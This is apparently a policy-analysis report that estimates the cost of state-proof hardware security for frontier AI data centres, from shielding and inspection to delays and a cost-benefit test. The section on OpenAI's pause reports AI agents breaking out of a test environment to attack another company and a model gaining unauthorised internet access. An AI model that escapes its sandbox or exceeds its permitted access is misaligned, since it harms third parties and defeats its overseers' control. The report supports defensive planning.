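Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. Fifty posts would need 250 people and cost $37.5 million a year, assuming $150,000 per person. That is equivalent, by Epoch AI's conversion, to buying another $156 million of servers. The company would have paid for some of these guards anyway, so the added cost is lower.

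### Inspecting the parts

Shielding a data hall is little help if a spying device arrives inside a new power supply. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling equipment and power systems, as well as computing hardware, before they are installed. The least expensive response is to inspect equipment when it arrives.

The SL5 draft requires companies to inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. They must also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work, keep an inventory of suppliers, and assess those suppliers continuously. Their contracts must hold subcontractors to the same requirements, and they must look into suppliers four or five steps up the supply chain.

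We found no public price for such a programme, but the labour cost is easy to estimate. If inspectors spent 100 hours on each of the reference cluster's roughly 7,000 racks, at $150 an hour, the work would cost about $105 million. Even five times that amount would be only 1.3% of the cluster's cost.

Some tests destroy the part, so a company can apply them only to a sample. If a fraction p of the parts have been altered, the probability that a random sample of n parts includes none of them is about (1 − p)^n. With 1% of accelerators altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered accelerator. At Exxact's price of about $41,900 per accelerator, destroying 300 would cost about $13 million.

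A careful attacker would alter far fewer. If only one accelerator in 10,000 were modified, the company would have to destroy about 30,000 to have the same 95% chance of finding one, at a cost of $1.3 billion. If the attacker modified a single accelerator out of 525,000, a sample of 300 would have a 1 in 1,750 chance of including it. Sampling can catch tampering across a production line, but it's a poor defence against one altered accelerator. To guard against that, the company has to X-ray every unit, control deliveries, and choose the units for each rack at random so that an attacker can't predict where a part will end up.

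All these tests also depend on an inspector recognising an altered part. A malicious circuit inside a chip with billions of transistors may look normal on an X-ray and pass every electrical test. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses all the chip's other protections. Inspection has to be combined with some control over who makes the parts.

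### Replacing Chinese components

AI data centres depend on some components from China. IAPS considers these especially risky because they could be tampered with and China could cut off the supply. It recommends that governments find out which components are involved and move their production to more trusted countries. The new supplier doesn't have to be American, so the cost is the difference between the Chinese price and the best price from countries such as Japan, Mexico or Germany.

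The reference cluster contains about $5 billion of network equipment, $4 billion of electrical equipment and $2 billion of cooling equipment. If a third of this $11 billion came from China and replacements cost 25% more, using them would add about $0.9 billion. If half came from China and replacements cost 50% more, it would add $2.75 billion. Neither estimate includes cheap parts inside the servers, such as circuit boards and capacitors, which could be harder to trace than to replace.

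Tracing where parts come from is difficult even for large equipment. CSIS reports that cooling systems labelled "Made in USA" typically contain 30% to 60% imported content, including specialised compressors. American factories meet only 55% of the country's demand for pumps and valves. These figures cover imports from every country, not just China, but they show why a buyer can't tell where the parts were made from where the equipment was assembled.

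IAPS notes that products made outside China may also be vulnerable, and a state can bribe a factory worker in a friendly country. The company would therefore pay for both replacement parts and inspection.

### Buying chips from domestic plants

The most expensive option is to make the leading chips in trusted plants in the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced accelerators, so this would mean buying from its Arizona plants or paying someone to build new ones.

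The SL5 draft calls for several suppliers where possible but doesn't require domestic chips. It says only that the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government buys chips from approved manufacturers, could help with some components. Private companies can use the programme only when working under a government contract.

If a plant already exists, the buyer's cost is the higher price of its chips. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has said that chips cost 50% more to produce in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to CSIS. That premium applies only to manufacturing, while the price of an accelerator also covers memory, assembly, design and the vendor's profit.

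If manufacturing the processors makes up 10% of the $22 billion spent on servers, or $2.2 billion, a 50% premium would add $1.1 billion. According to CSIS, semiconductors account for up to 87% of the value of an AI server, or about $19 billion for the reference cluster. A 50% premium on all of that would add $9.6 billion, which is an upper limit. The memory makers and NVIDIA would have to raise their prices by 50% too, which is unlikely unless they also had to move their production.

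The Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade group that funded the CSIS brief, represents technology companies that tariffs on imported chips would hurt, so it has an interest in high estimates of the cost of making chips domestically. CSIS's other figures suggest a smaller gap. After subsidies, a plant for older types of logic chip costs 10% more to build in the United States than in Taiwan and 35% more to run.

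Moving chip production from Taiwan to Arizona makes it easier for the US government to vet workers and protect the site, but it doesn't remove the risk of a corrupt employee. If the memory is still made abroad and the chips are still assembled there, an attacker can tamper with them at those sites instead.

### Who pays for a new plant

The cost is much higher if the buyer has to pay for construction. CSIS cites an industry estimate that companies have committed $630 billion to the American chip supply chain, across 140 projects in 28 states. That is nearly 16 times the cost of the reference cluster, and counting all of it as security would make protecting AI training seem prohibitively expensive.

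The cost of a trusted supplier depends heavily on what the money buys. In 2024 the US government announced an award of up to $3 billion to Intel for Secure Enclave, a programme that adds protected production of advanced defence chips at a company that already makes chips. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona, which it put at a total of $165 billion in 2025, pays for the plants themselves. Both figures are announced amounts rather than audited spending, and an estimator would need to confirm the current amounts before using them.

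TSMC's Arizona plants can supply makers of phones and ordinary servers as well as AI developers, and those customers pay for most of the construction through the prices of their chips. Governments also have reasons unrelated to model weights for subsidising plants, such as creating jobs and protecting the chip supply against a war over Taiwan. Investors had already committed the $630 billion without any SL5 cluster to supply, so none of it is an incremental cost of protecting one.

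If nobody has yet decided to build a plant, the estimator has to assign a share of its cost to security. Suppose a new programme costs $200 billion. The table shows the result of charging the whole security share to one reference cluster, or of dividing it equally among ten.

| Share assigned to security | Total security cost | One cluster pays | Ten clusters share, cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | 5% overhead | $0.2 billion, or 0.5% |
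| 10% | $20 billion | 50% overhead | $2 billion, or 5% |
| 50% | $100 billion | 250% overhead | $10 billion, or 25% |
| 100% | $200 billion | 500% overhead | $20 billion, or 50% |

One defensible way to choose the share is to compare the plant with the one the manufacturer would otherwise have built. If the American plant costs 10% more, as CSIS found for older types of chip, an equivalent plant in Taiwan would cost about $182 billion, and the premium for building in the United States is about $18 billion. If protected AI clusters buy a tenth of the output, their part of the premium is about $1.8 billion, less than 1% of the $200 billion.

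This method leaves out the higher running costs, which the plant would recover through its prices. An estimator who uses the price of domestic chips should not also add a share of the plant's construction cost, because the price already includes it.

The security share would be much larger for a plant that only made chips for protected clusters, because no other customers would help pay for its equipment and it might stand idle between orders. A government might still want one for a few critical parts, such as the chip that holds a root of trust, which doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing. If a dedicated plant made the accelerators themselves, they would replace chips that the company would otherwise have bought from TSMC, so only the cost above TSMC's price would be a security cost.

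## The cost of delay

A year's delay in opening a one-gigawatt cluster would cost about $5.4 billion, according to a model from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. That is about seven times the $750 million assumed earlier for casings and a shared chip redesign. A company can avoid most of this delay by ordering protection early enough, but slower research is harder to avoid, and its cost is harder to estimate.

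### What a late opening costs

Accelerators earn the most when they are new. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with Blackwell-generation chips would bring in nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. As better chips came out, its revenue could fall to tens of millions a month before the owner replaced the equipment. NVIDIA's 2024 decision to release new chips every year instead of every two may make rental prices fall faster.

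The Carnegie model adds up the costs and revenues of a hypothetical American site over 12 years, plus the site's estimated value afterwards. It assumes that each chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that customers use 70% of the capacity, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years with new ones that are about as profitable. It discounts future money by 6% a year, after inflation. On these assumptions, the site is worth roughly $10 billion.

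A three-month delay reduces that value by $178 million, a one-year delay by $543 million (about 5.5%), and an 18-month delay by $877 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, less than a one-year delay.

Most of this loss comes from discounting delayed profits at 6% a year. Moving every payment and receipt back a year lowers the project's present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, almost exactly the model's result. The estimate doesn't include customers or a research lead lost to a competitor, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues give both as reasons why speed matters to a company that trains its own models.

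Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the financial analysis similar at a gigawatt, because the largest costs grow roughly in proportion to computing capacity. Multiplying the one-year figure by ten gives $5.4 billion for a gigawatt, or 13.6% of the reference cluster's $40 billion construction cost. This percentage is higher than the 5.5% because the 5.5% is a share of the site's estimated value, which is much larger than its construction cost.

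Linear scaling may still be inaccurate. A gigawatt site usually opens in stages, so a late shield in one building needn't stop the others from earning money. But if a training run needs the whole site, one late building can delay it. The developer may also be able to reduce its loss by renting computing elsewhere while it waits, but it would lose more if it fell behind a competitor.

The loss also depends on whether the chips have arrived. They usually come near the end of construction, so a delay before then postpones the largest payment as well as the revenue. If they arrive before the shielded hall is ready, the company has bought equipment that loses value in a warehouse. By Epoch AI's conversion factors, the capital cost of the reference cluster is about $8.2 billion a year, or $0.68 billion a month.

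| Effect of the delay | Basis for the estimate | Cost per month for a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project moves back, including the purchase of chips | Carnegie's one-year loss, scaled up | $0.45 billion |
| A finished cluster stands idle | Yearly capital cost of the reference cluster | $0.68 billion |
| A finished cluster stands idle | Carnegie's initial rental revenue, scaled up | Nearly $2 billion |

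The last two rows are alternative measures of the same loss, so an estimate should include only one. The revenue figure is less reliable, because rental prices are harder to predict than equipment costs. All the monthly figures are approximate. Carnegie's model discounts money in whole years, so one more month of delay can push a chip purchase into the next year and make the delay look cheaper than it is.

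Security work delays a data centre's opening only if it takes longer than everything else the site is waiting for. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes 30 months to start operating if it waits for a grid connection, and 18 months if it generates its own power at first. A shielded hall that took 24 months to build would therefore add no delay at a site waiting for the grid and six months at one generating its own power.

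### Building in, retrofitting or preparing

A company can build protection in from the start, add it to a working cluster, or prepare the site so that it can switch to full protection later.

Building security features into the chip is the simplest choice if the company decides early. If it asks for them well before tapeout, when the vendor sends the finished design to the factory, it may get a protected chip on the vendor's normal schedule. If it asks too late and waits for a redesign, it could lose one to four years, which is how long Petrie and Aarne estimate it takes to change a leading chip. At Carnegie's 6% discount rate, that wait would cost roughly $5 billion to $21 billion per gigawatt.

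The company could also build an unprotected cluster now and order protected chips for the next one. It would avoid the wait, but the weights of any model it trained in the meantime would be easier to steal.

Retrofitting is more expensive because the company has to undo finished work. IAPS argues that including security from the start is cheaper and sometimes necessary. For example, a company can't add a hardware root of trust to a finished accelerator chip that lacks one. If a company replaced the reference cluster's $22 billion of servers, sold the old ones for half that amount, and kept the cluster offline for six months, the servers would cost a net $11 billion and the idle time about $4 billion. The total would be about $15 billion before any work on the building.

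The company could avoid most of that expense by retrofitting the hall when it would have replaced the chips anyway, because it would then pay only the added cost of protected ones. It could also move the old accelerators to work that doesn't involve valuable weights. But a company that suddenly needs protection may not be able to wait for the next replacement.

The SL5 Task Force therefore wants companies to prepare so that SL5 is achievable by 2028 or 2029 and activation takes no more than six months.

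A company that prepares still has to buy protected chips and build a suitable hall before it knows whether it will need them. It can postpone the parts of SL5 that slow its work, such as encryption between accelerators and the strictest rules for researchers. But some precautions can't wait. If nobody supervised the builders, a listening device may already be inside a wall, and activating SL5 won't remove it or recover weights that were stolen earlier.

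| Schedule | Assumed disruption | Cost of the disruption on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Build in from the start | Opens three months late | $1.4 billion |
| Retrofit | Six months offline, plus replacement servers | $15 billion |
| Prepare and activate later | One to six months offline | $0.7 billion to $4.1 billion |

These durations are assumptions, and the table leaves out the price of the protection. The six-month target isn't an estimate of how long training would have to stop, since the company might keep the cluster running during much of the changeover. Trials could provide a better estimate by timing the changeover and recording which steps required the machines to stop. Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

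### Slower research

A protected cluster can open on time and still produce a model late because its researchers work more slowly. One reason is that the SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so engineers there cannot use tools that let them type a command, see the result immediately and choose the next one.

Suppose a training run starts to go wrong and an engineer wants to examine the model's internal activity. Today the engineer might open a session on the cluster and try several ideas within an hour. Under the draft, the engineer would write a program outside the enclave, try it on a less sensitive model, and submit it for testing and a cryptographic signature. The program could run on the real weights only after it was signed, and its output would have to fit through the capped connection. If the first result raised a new question, the engineer would have to repeat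 the process with a new program.

Small waits add up when work depends on repeated attempts. An engineer who needs 30 minutes to write and run each attempt can make 16 in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing add 90 minutes to each attempt, the engineer can make only four, unless they can prepare several at once.

Other rules add further delays. Two people must approve operations that the company classes as sensitive, particularly those involving weights or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the draft's highest clearance. If automated screening flags new training data, a person must also review it before the company can release it.

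Some people in AI safety expect state-proof security to slow research greatly. They argue that researchers would need approval for more experiments and learn less from other teams. Limits on outgoing data could block some experiments, since detailed measurements of a model may reveal information about its weights. The security could hinder safety research more than other work, because much of safety research involves testing the most capable models in many ways. If researchers also lost unrestricted use of the newest model as an assistant, the delay would grow as models became better at research.

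The reply is that most research can run outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues allow rapid prototyping on the rest of the protected network, even with code that hasn't passed full human review. AI models can write and run experiments there in confined environments with limited privileges. A protected model could also send an experiment plan to less capable models outside the enclave, which would carry it out.

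This would work well for testing a new training method on a small model, or for writing and debugging most code. It would help much less with work that needs the protected weights. The draft puts training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour) inside the enclave. Researchers outside the enclave would still be on an isolated network, so they couldn't freely download a new software library or dataset.

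The overall slowdown depends on how much of the research needs the enclave. If a fraction f of the work has to happen there and takes k times as long, the whole programme takes 1 + f(k − 1) times as long. With a threefold slowdown, a 12-month programme takes 14.4 months if 10% of the work is inside the enclave and 21.6 months if 40% is. This assumes researchers do one task after another, so a team that can work on something else while it waits would lose less time.

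Nobody appears to have published measurements of f or k for a frontier developer. The monthly costs of a late cluster can't replace these measurements, because the accelerators may be running other useful work while one project waits. A company could measure the effect by having one team work under the draft's rules for a few months and comparing its progress with a similar team's.

### OpenAI's pause

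In August 2026, OpenAI gave some evidence of how much delay a developer will accept for security. In July, its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack. OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

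OpenAI has not given a single length for this pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Separately, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

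A spokesperson said Astra's release had also been "delayed a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face attack and partly because of extra time spent making the release safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no total. The nearest outside figure covers only the computing used to investigate the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put this at $4 million to $15 million. The capital cost of leaving the whole reference cluster idle for two weeks would be about $0.3 billion, but this isn't an estimate of OpenAI's loss because the company continued other research and product work.

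OpenAI also accepted a continuing cost: it estimated that monitoring its models would use computing equal to about 20% of the inference it monitored, including inference during reinforcement learning. If monitored inference made up half of a cluster's work, the extra computing would be 10% of the cluster, or $4 billion at the reference price. OpenAI hasn't published the actual share.

The pause wasn't a test of SL5 hardware. OpenAI's measures included stronger isolation for programs and networks, closer monitoring, and better protection and encryption for model weights. It didn't report replacing accelerators, adding tamper-responsive casings or building shielded rooms. OpenAI was also mainly responding to the danger that its own models might attack other systems, whereas SL5 hardware is mainly meant to stop a state from stealing the weights.

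OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both interruptions followed security incidents, and OpenAI could make many of the changes in software within weeks. A company waiting for a protected chip might have to accept a delay of years to prevent a theft, without any sign that one was under way.

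## The total for clusters of different sizes

Hardware security would add about $15 billion to the $40 billion reference cluster under middle assumptions, with a range of $3 billion to $56 billion. Protecting a five-gigawatt cluster would cost about $75 billion under the same assumptions. The cost of protecting a one-gigawatt cluster would reach $100 billion only if training slowed down far more than it has in any test of accelerators that encrypt their links in hardware.

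### Adding up the parts

An estimator can combine the five kinds of cost in one formula:

Incremental cost = R/m + N × c + S + x × (B + N × c + S) + D

- R is the one-off cost of redesigning the chip, and m is the number of equal clusters that share it.
- N is the number of accelerators, and c is what casings and repairs add to the cost of each.
- S is the extra cost of the building, guards and suppliers.
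- B is the price of the unprotected cluster.
- x is the extra compute that makes up for slower training. If every step takes 13% longer, x is 0.13.
- D is the cost of opening late.

The extra accelerators need casings and shielded floor space too, so x multiplies the price of a protected cluster, not just B.

The slowdown should be counted only once, so if a developer buys no extra compute, x is zero and the longer training run is counted under D. If steps take 13% longer, a 90-day run takes about 102 days. At Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 billion for a gigawatt, the 12 extra days cost about $280 million. For a cluster that trains all year, the slowdown costs $1.1 billion. Buying the extra compute instead costs $5.3 billion upfront, which also comes to about $1.1 billion a year.

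The yearly figure depends on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of a gigawatt at about $13 billion if servers and network equipment last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The same slowdown would cost $1.7 billion a year in the first case and $0.9 billion in the second.

Overlapping delays don't add together either. If protected chips arrive a year late and the shielded hall is six months late, the cluster opens a year late, not 18 months late.

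### One gigawatt

In the table, "measured" means someone tested real machines, "quoted" means a published price, model or vendor's claim, and "assumed" means a placeholder. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Part of the cost | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chip redesign | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Casings | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | Assumed: $200, $1,000 or $10,000 per accelerator |
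| Repairs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.6 | Assumed: 1% or 5% of units fail yearly and staff replace them, or 5% fail and stay in place |
| Extra compute | 0.8 | 5.3 | 16.0 | Low quoted (2% of throughput lost, NVIDIA's claim for inference); middle measured (steps 13% longer); high assumed (steps 40% longer) |
| Shielded building | 1.3 | 5.0 | 13.0 | Low and middle: quoted prices, assumed floor area; high assumed |
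| Offices, guards and conduit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Office prices quoted, the rest assumed |
| Inspection and suppliers | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Assumed, except for a quoted premium on American-made chips in the high case |
| Protection for the extra compute | 0.04 | 0.9 | 9.7 | Calculated from the other rows |
| Delay | 0 | 1.4 | 5.4 | Quoted cost of delay; assumed length of zero, three or twelve months |
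| Total | 2.8 | 15 | 56 | |
| Overhead | 7% | 38% | 140% | |

Only the middle slowdown is a measurement of training, and the total leaves out slower research.

The high supply cost includes making the processors in Arizona at a 50% premium. The premium applies only to what the chip manufacturer receives, which is a small part of a data centre's cost. The analyst Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts the manufacturer's share at $1.1 billion per gigawatt, plus $0.3 billion if it also makes the ordinary processors. A 50% premium on both adds $0.7 billion per gigawatt.

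A tariff gives a rough check on the supply row, since it also raises the price of parts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it. The tariff would cost a 100-megawatt site $172 million over its life, or about $1.7 billion for a one-gigawatt site. That is between the middle and high estimates for inspection and suppliers.

The high total is probably too pessimistic, because a developer wouldn't accept all the high costs at once. It is based on the developer waiting a year for protected equipment and still getting chips that make training steps 40% longer. If waiting a year instead got the developer chips that made steps only 13% longer, it would cost $5.4 billion and save about $17 billion. The total would then be about $39 billion, even with every other input at its highest.

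### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where better evidence would help most.

| Input that changes | Total at its low value | Total at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Training slowdown | $9.8 billion | $27.7 billion |
| Shielded building | $10.9 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Casings | $14.6 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Delay | $13.7 billion | $19.1 billion |
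| Inspection and suppliers | $14.0 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Chip redesign | $14.9 billion | $15.3 billion |

The total is most sensitive to the slowdown, then to the cost of shielding. Testing a training run across several racks and having an engineer design a shielded hall would therefore improve the estimate far more than pricing the chip redesign more accurately.

More expensive hardware raises the cost of a slowdown but not the cost of a casing. A Vera Rubin rack may cost about $9.1 million, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Fitting $1,000 casings to its 72 accelerators would add $72,000, or 0.8%. A 13% slowdown at a one-gigawatt data center costing $47 billion would cost $6.2 billion, compared with $5.3 billion on the reference cluster, while the casings would cost about half as much as on the reference cluster.

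### Five gigawatts and a year of construction

At the reference price, a five-gigawatt cluster costs $200 billion. The chip redesign still costs at most $500 million, but the other costs grow roughly in proportion to the cluster. The loss of training speed may grow faster than that, since a larger cluster sends more data between racks.

The largest scale is everything that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build in a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tracks the four companies' capital spending, reports that their plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by the end of October. They had spent more than $515 billion by then. The table uses $725 billion.

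| Inputs | Reference cluster, $40 billion | Five gigawatts, $200 billion | One year of construction, $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2.8 billion | $14 billion | $51 billion |
| Middle | $15 billion | $75 billion | $270 billion |
| High | $56 billion | $277 billion | $1 trillion |

The reference cluster is a reasonable model for the companies' data centres. Google told investors that 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres, almost the same split as in the reference cluster.

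But the last column greatly overstates the cost of protecting AI training. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business, and much of what cloud companies build serves ordinary customers or runs finished models. If 25% of the $725 billion went to clusters that needed SL5, protection would cost about $13 billion with the low inputs, $68 billion with the middle ones and $250 billion with the high ones. That share is an assumption, because the companies don't publish how much they spend on frontier training.

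The $725 billion also leaves out some relevant sites. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings. Much of that cost may never appear in Meta's capital spending.

The formula assumes that a developer can buy more accelerators to make up for a slowdown. One company may be able to do that, but if the whole industry were protected, developers might not be able to find 13% more accelerators in a year when suppliers are already late. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Without the extra accelerators, developers would have to accept slower training.

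### What it takes to reach $1 billion or $100 billion

Dividing a claimed cost by the price of what it protects gives a break-even overhead. An estimator can use this to test the claim without determining every input.

| Incremental cost | $40 billion | $200 billion | $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| $10 billion | 25% | 5% | 1.4% |
| $100 billion | 250% | 50% | 14% |
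| $300 billion | 750% | 150% | 41% |

A few security measures are enough to bring the total into the billions of dollars. For the reference cluster, shielding only the data halls would by itself cost more than $1 billion.

The total for a one-gigawatt cluster could reach $100 billion if training slowed severely. If Rubin's traffic between racks had to pass through the ordinary processors at Blackwell's speed, training steps could take 2.9 times as long. With the other inputs at their middle values, the total would then be about $98 billion. The total could also reach $100 billion if the buyer paid to rebuild the supply chain, for example by paying half the cost of a $200 billion programme of new chip plants.

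At five gigawatts, the cost reaches $100 billion under less extreme assumptions. With the other inputs at their middle values, it reaches that total if steps take about 24% longer. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of that size when they trained with 8-bit numbers, although their setup was probably not well tuned. The cost could therefore pass $100 billion with hardware that companies can already buy.

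For a full year of construction, the break-even overhead is 14%, close to the 13% slowdown in the middle case. Applied to everything the four companies build, that slowdown alone would cost nearly $100 billion, not counting casings or shielded walls. Anyone who claims that security costs hundreds of billions should therefore state how much computing it would protect.

### How quickly clusters are growing

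At least one cluster in operation is now at least as large as the reference cluster. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, which would cost about $50 billion at the reference price. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had listed the site at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts.

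The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which is less than half of five gigawatts. It would cost about $90 billion at the reference price. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the cost could easily be as low as $65 billion or as high as $127 billion.

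If the record for power at one site kept doubling every ten months, as it has in the past, it would reach five gigawatts around the middle of 2028, more than twice the size of the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then. Part of the gap may arise because Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has started. But a company that hasn't started construction by now would have to build very quickly to finish five gigawatts by 2028.

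A cluster of this size is more plausible around 2030. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a possible 2030 training run that would use five gigawatts and require a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta has designed its Hyperion site in Louisiana for five gigawatts, but the first two may not be finished until 2030 (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI also expects single sites to cost as much as $200 billion within a few years, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center*.

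Total spending is growing faster than the largest planned sites. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Forecasts of large cloud companies' spending and of AI spending that year range from about $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* puts the total for a broader group of nine American and Chinese companies above $1.5 trillion.

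金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) reports that Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. Jefferies also found that lenders were becoming less willing to finance AI projects, even though the consensus forecast for the four companies' capital spending in 2027 was $1.04 trillion.

### A trillion-dollar cluster

A $1 trillion cluster would have 25 gigawatts of computing equipment at the reference price. If the overheads were the same as for a one-gigawatt cluster, protecting it would cost about $70 billion with the low inputs, $370 billion with the middle ones and $1.4 trillion with the high ones. The break-even overhead, at which protection would cost $100 billion, would be only 10%.

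At that size, the overhead would be about 14%, or more than $140 billion, even if NVIDIA's claimed 2% loss for inference also held for training and only the data halls needed shielding. This estimate uses middle values for the other inputs. To stay below $100 billion, the developer would also have to avoid the three-month delay and save on casings, inspection or suppliers.

The percentages could fall before anyone builds such a cluster, because manufacturers would have made millions of casings by then and chip designers would have had several generations to reduce the slowdown. The percentages could also rise if the speed of accelerators grows faster than the speed of their encrypted links.

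The cluster itself may be years away. If capacity keeps doubling every ten months, one site would reach 25 gigawatts in about 2030. If it doubles roughly every 21 months, the slower pace implied by the planned sites in Epoch AI's data, that would take until about 2034. Money is another limit. NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026) reports an ICICI Bank forecast that the four companies and Oracle will together spend about $1.2 trillion in 2030. A trillion-dollar site would take more than four-fifths of that if they paid for it in one year.

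### Comparison with the published "tens of billions"

IFP's "tens of billions" covers whole SL5 facilities, so it should be compared with the $55 billion that a protected gigawatt costs under middle assumptions. At that price, a budget of $20 billion to $90 billion would buy about 0.4 to 1.6 gigawatts.

The two estimates agree if the government wants facilities of roughly that size. They would conflict if the facilities had to hold a five-gigawatt training cluster, which would cost about $275 billion with protection and $200 billion without it. Without knowing the sites' capacity, we can't use IFP's figure to check the 38% overhead, because a $50 billion budget would still buy about half a gigawatt even with an overhead of 140%.

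## When the cost is justified

Protection is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss from theft and sabotage by more than it costs. If an attack would cause a loss of $100 billion, $4 billion of protection has to cut the probability of that attack by more than four percentage points. At $15 billion, the middle estimate for the reference cluster, protection would have to cut it by more than 15 points. A company's own losses would rarely justify spending that much, but harm to the public could, especially once models can automate AI research.

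### The basic test

Suppose a cluster with ordinary security has a probability p of suffering a theft or an act of sabotage during its working life, and protection lowers that probability to q. If the attack would cause a loss L and the protection has an incremental cost C, the protection is worth buying when

(p − q) × L > C

Dividing C by L gives the smallest cut in probability that would pay for the protection.

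| Loss from an attack | Protection costs $4 billion | Protection costs $15 billion | Protection costs $56 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 20 points | 75 points | Never worth it |
| $100 billion | 4 points | 15 points | 56 points |
| $500 billion | 0.8 points | 3 points | 11 points |

The $20 billion row could represent a company's private loss. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company still has the model it paid to train. But it loses sales if the thief competes with it, and customers if they stop trusting it. Even these losses may not occur. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public might never hear of a theft, in which case the company would face no direct consequences for harm to its users or to national security.

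The larger losses include harm to other people. For example, anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says his research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. If the private loss is $20 billion and the public harm is $80 billion, the $15 billion of protection needs to cut the risk by 15 percentage points to break even, compared with 75 if only the private loss counts. Both loss figures are assumptions, and the public harm is very hard to estimate.

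### How much protection to buy

A package of measures can be worth its price under the basic test even when a smaller package would be better value. A company should keep adding protection only while each extra dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb turned this idea into a widely used model in 2002. They assumed that spending always reduces the risk, but each dollar reduces it by less than the one before. For two broad families of risk curves, they showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the added protection.

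One of those families shows where the number comes from. Suppose the probability of a successful attack starts at v, and each dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk remains. After spending z, the probability is v × e^(−uz), where u measures how effective the spending is. The company wants to minimise its spending plus its remaining expected loss:

z + vL × e^(−uz)

Total cost is lowest when one more dollar of security spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, so the best amount to spend is z = ln(uvL) / u. That amount is a fraction ln(x) / x of the expected loss vL, where x = uvL. The fraction is largest when x = e (about 2.718), where it equals 1/e.

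If there is a 50% risk of a $100 billion loss, the expected loss is $50 billion. The best amount to spend on security then depends on how much it costs to halve the risk.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5.1 billion | 10% | 1.4% |
| $10 billion | $17.9 billion | 36% | 14% |
| $25 billion | $11.8 billion | 24% | 36% |
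| $40 billion | Nothing | 0% | 50% |

Very effective protection costs little because the company soon has almost no risk left to remove. Very ineffective protection isn't worth buying at all.

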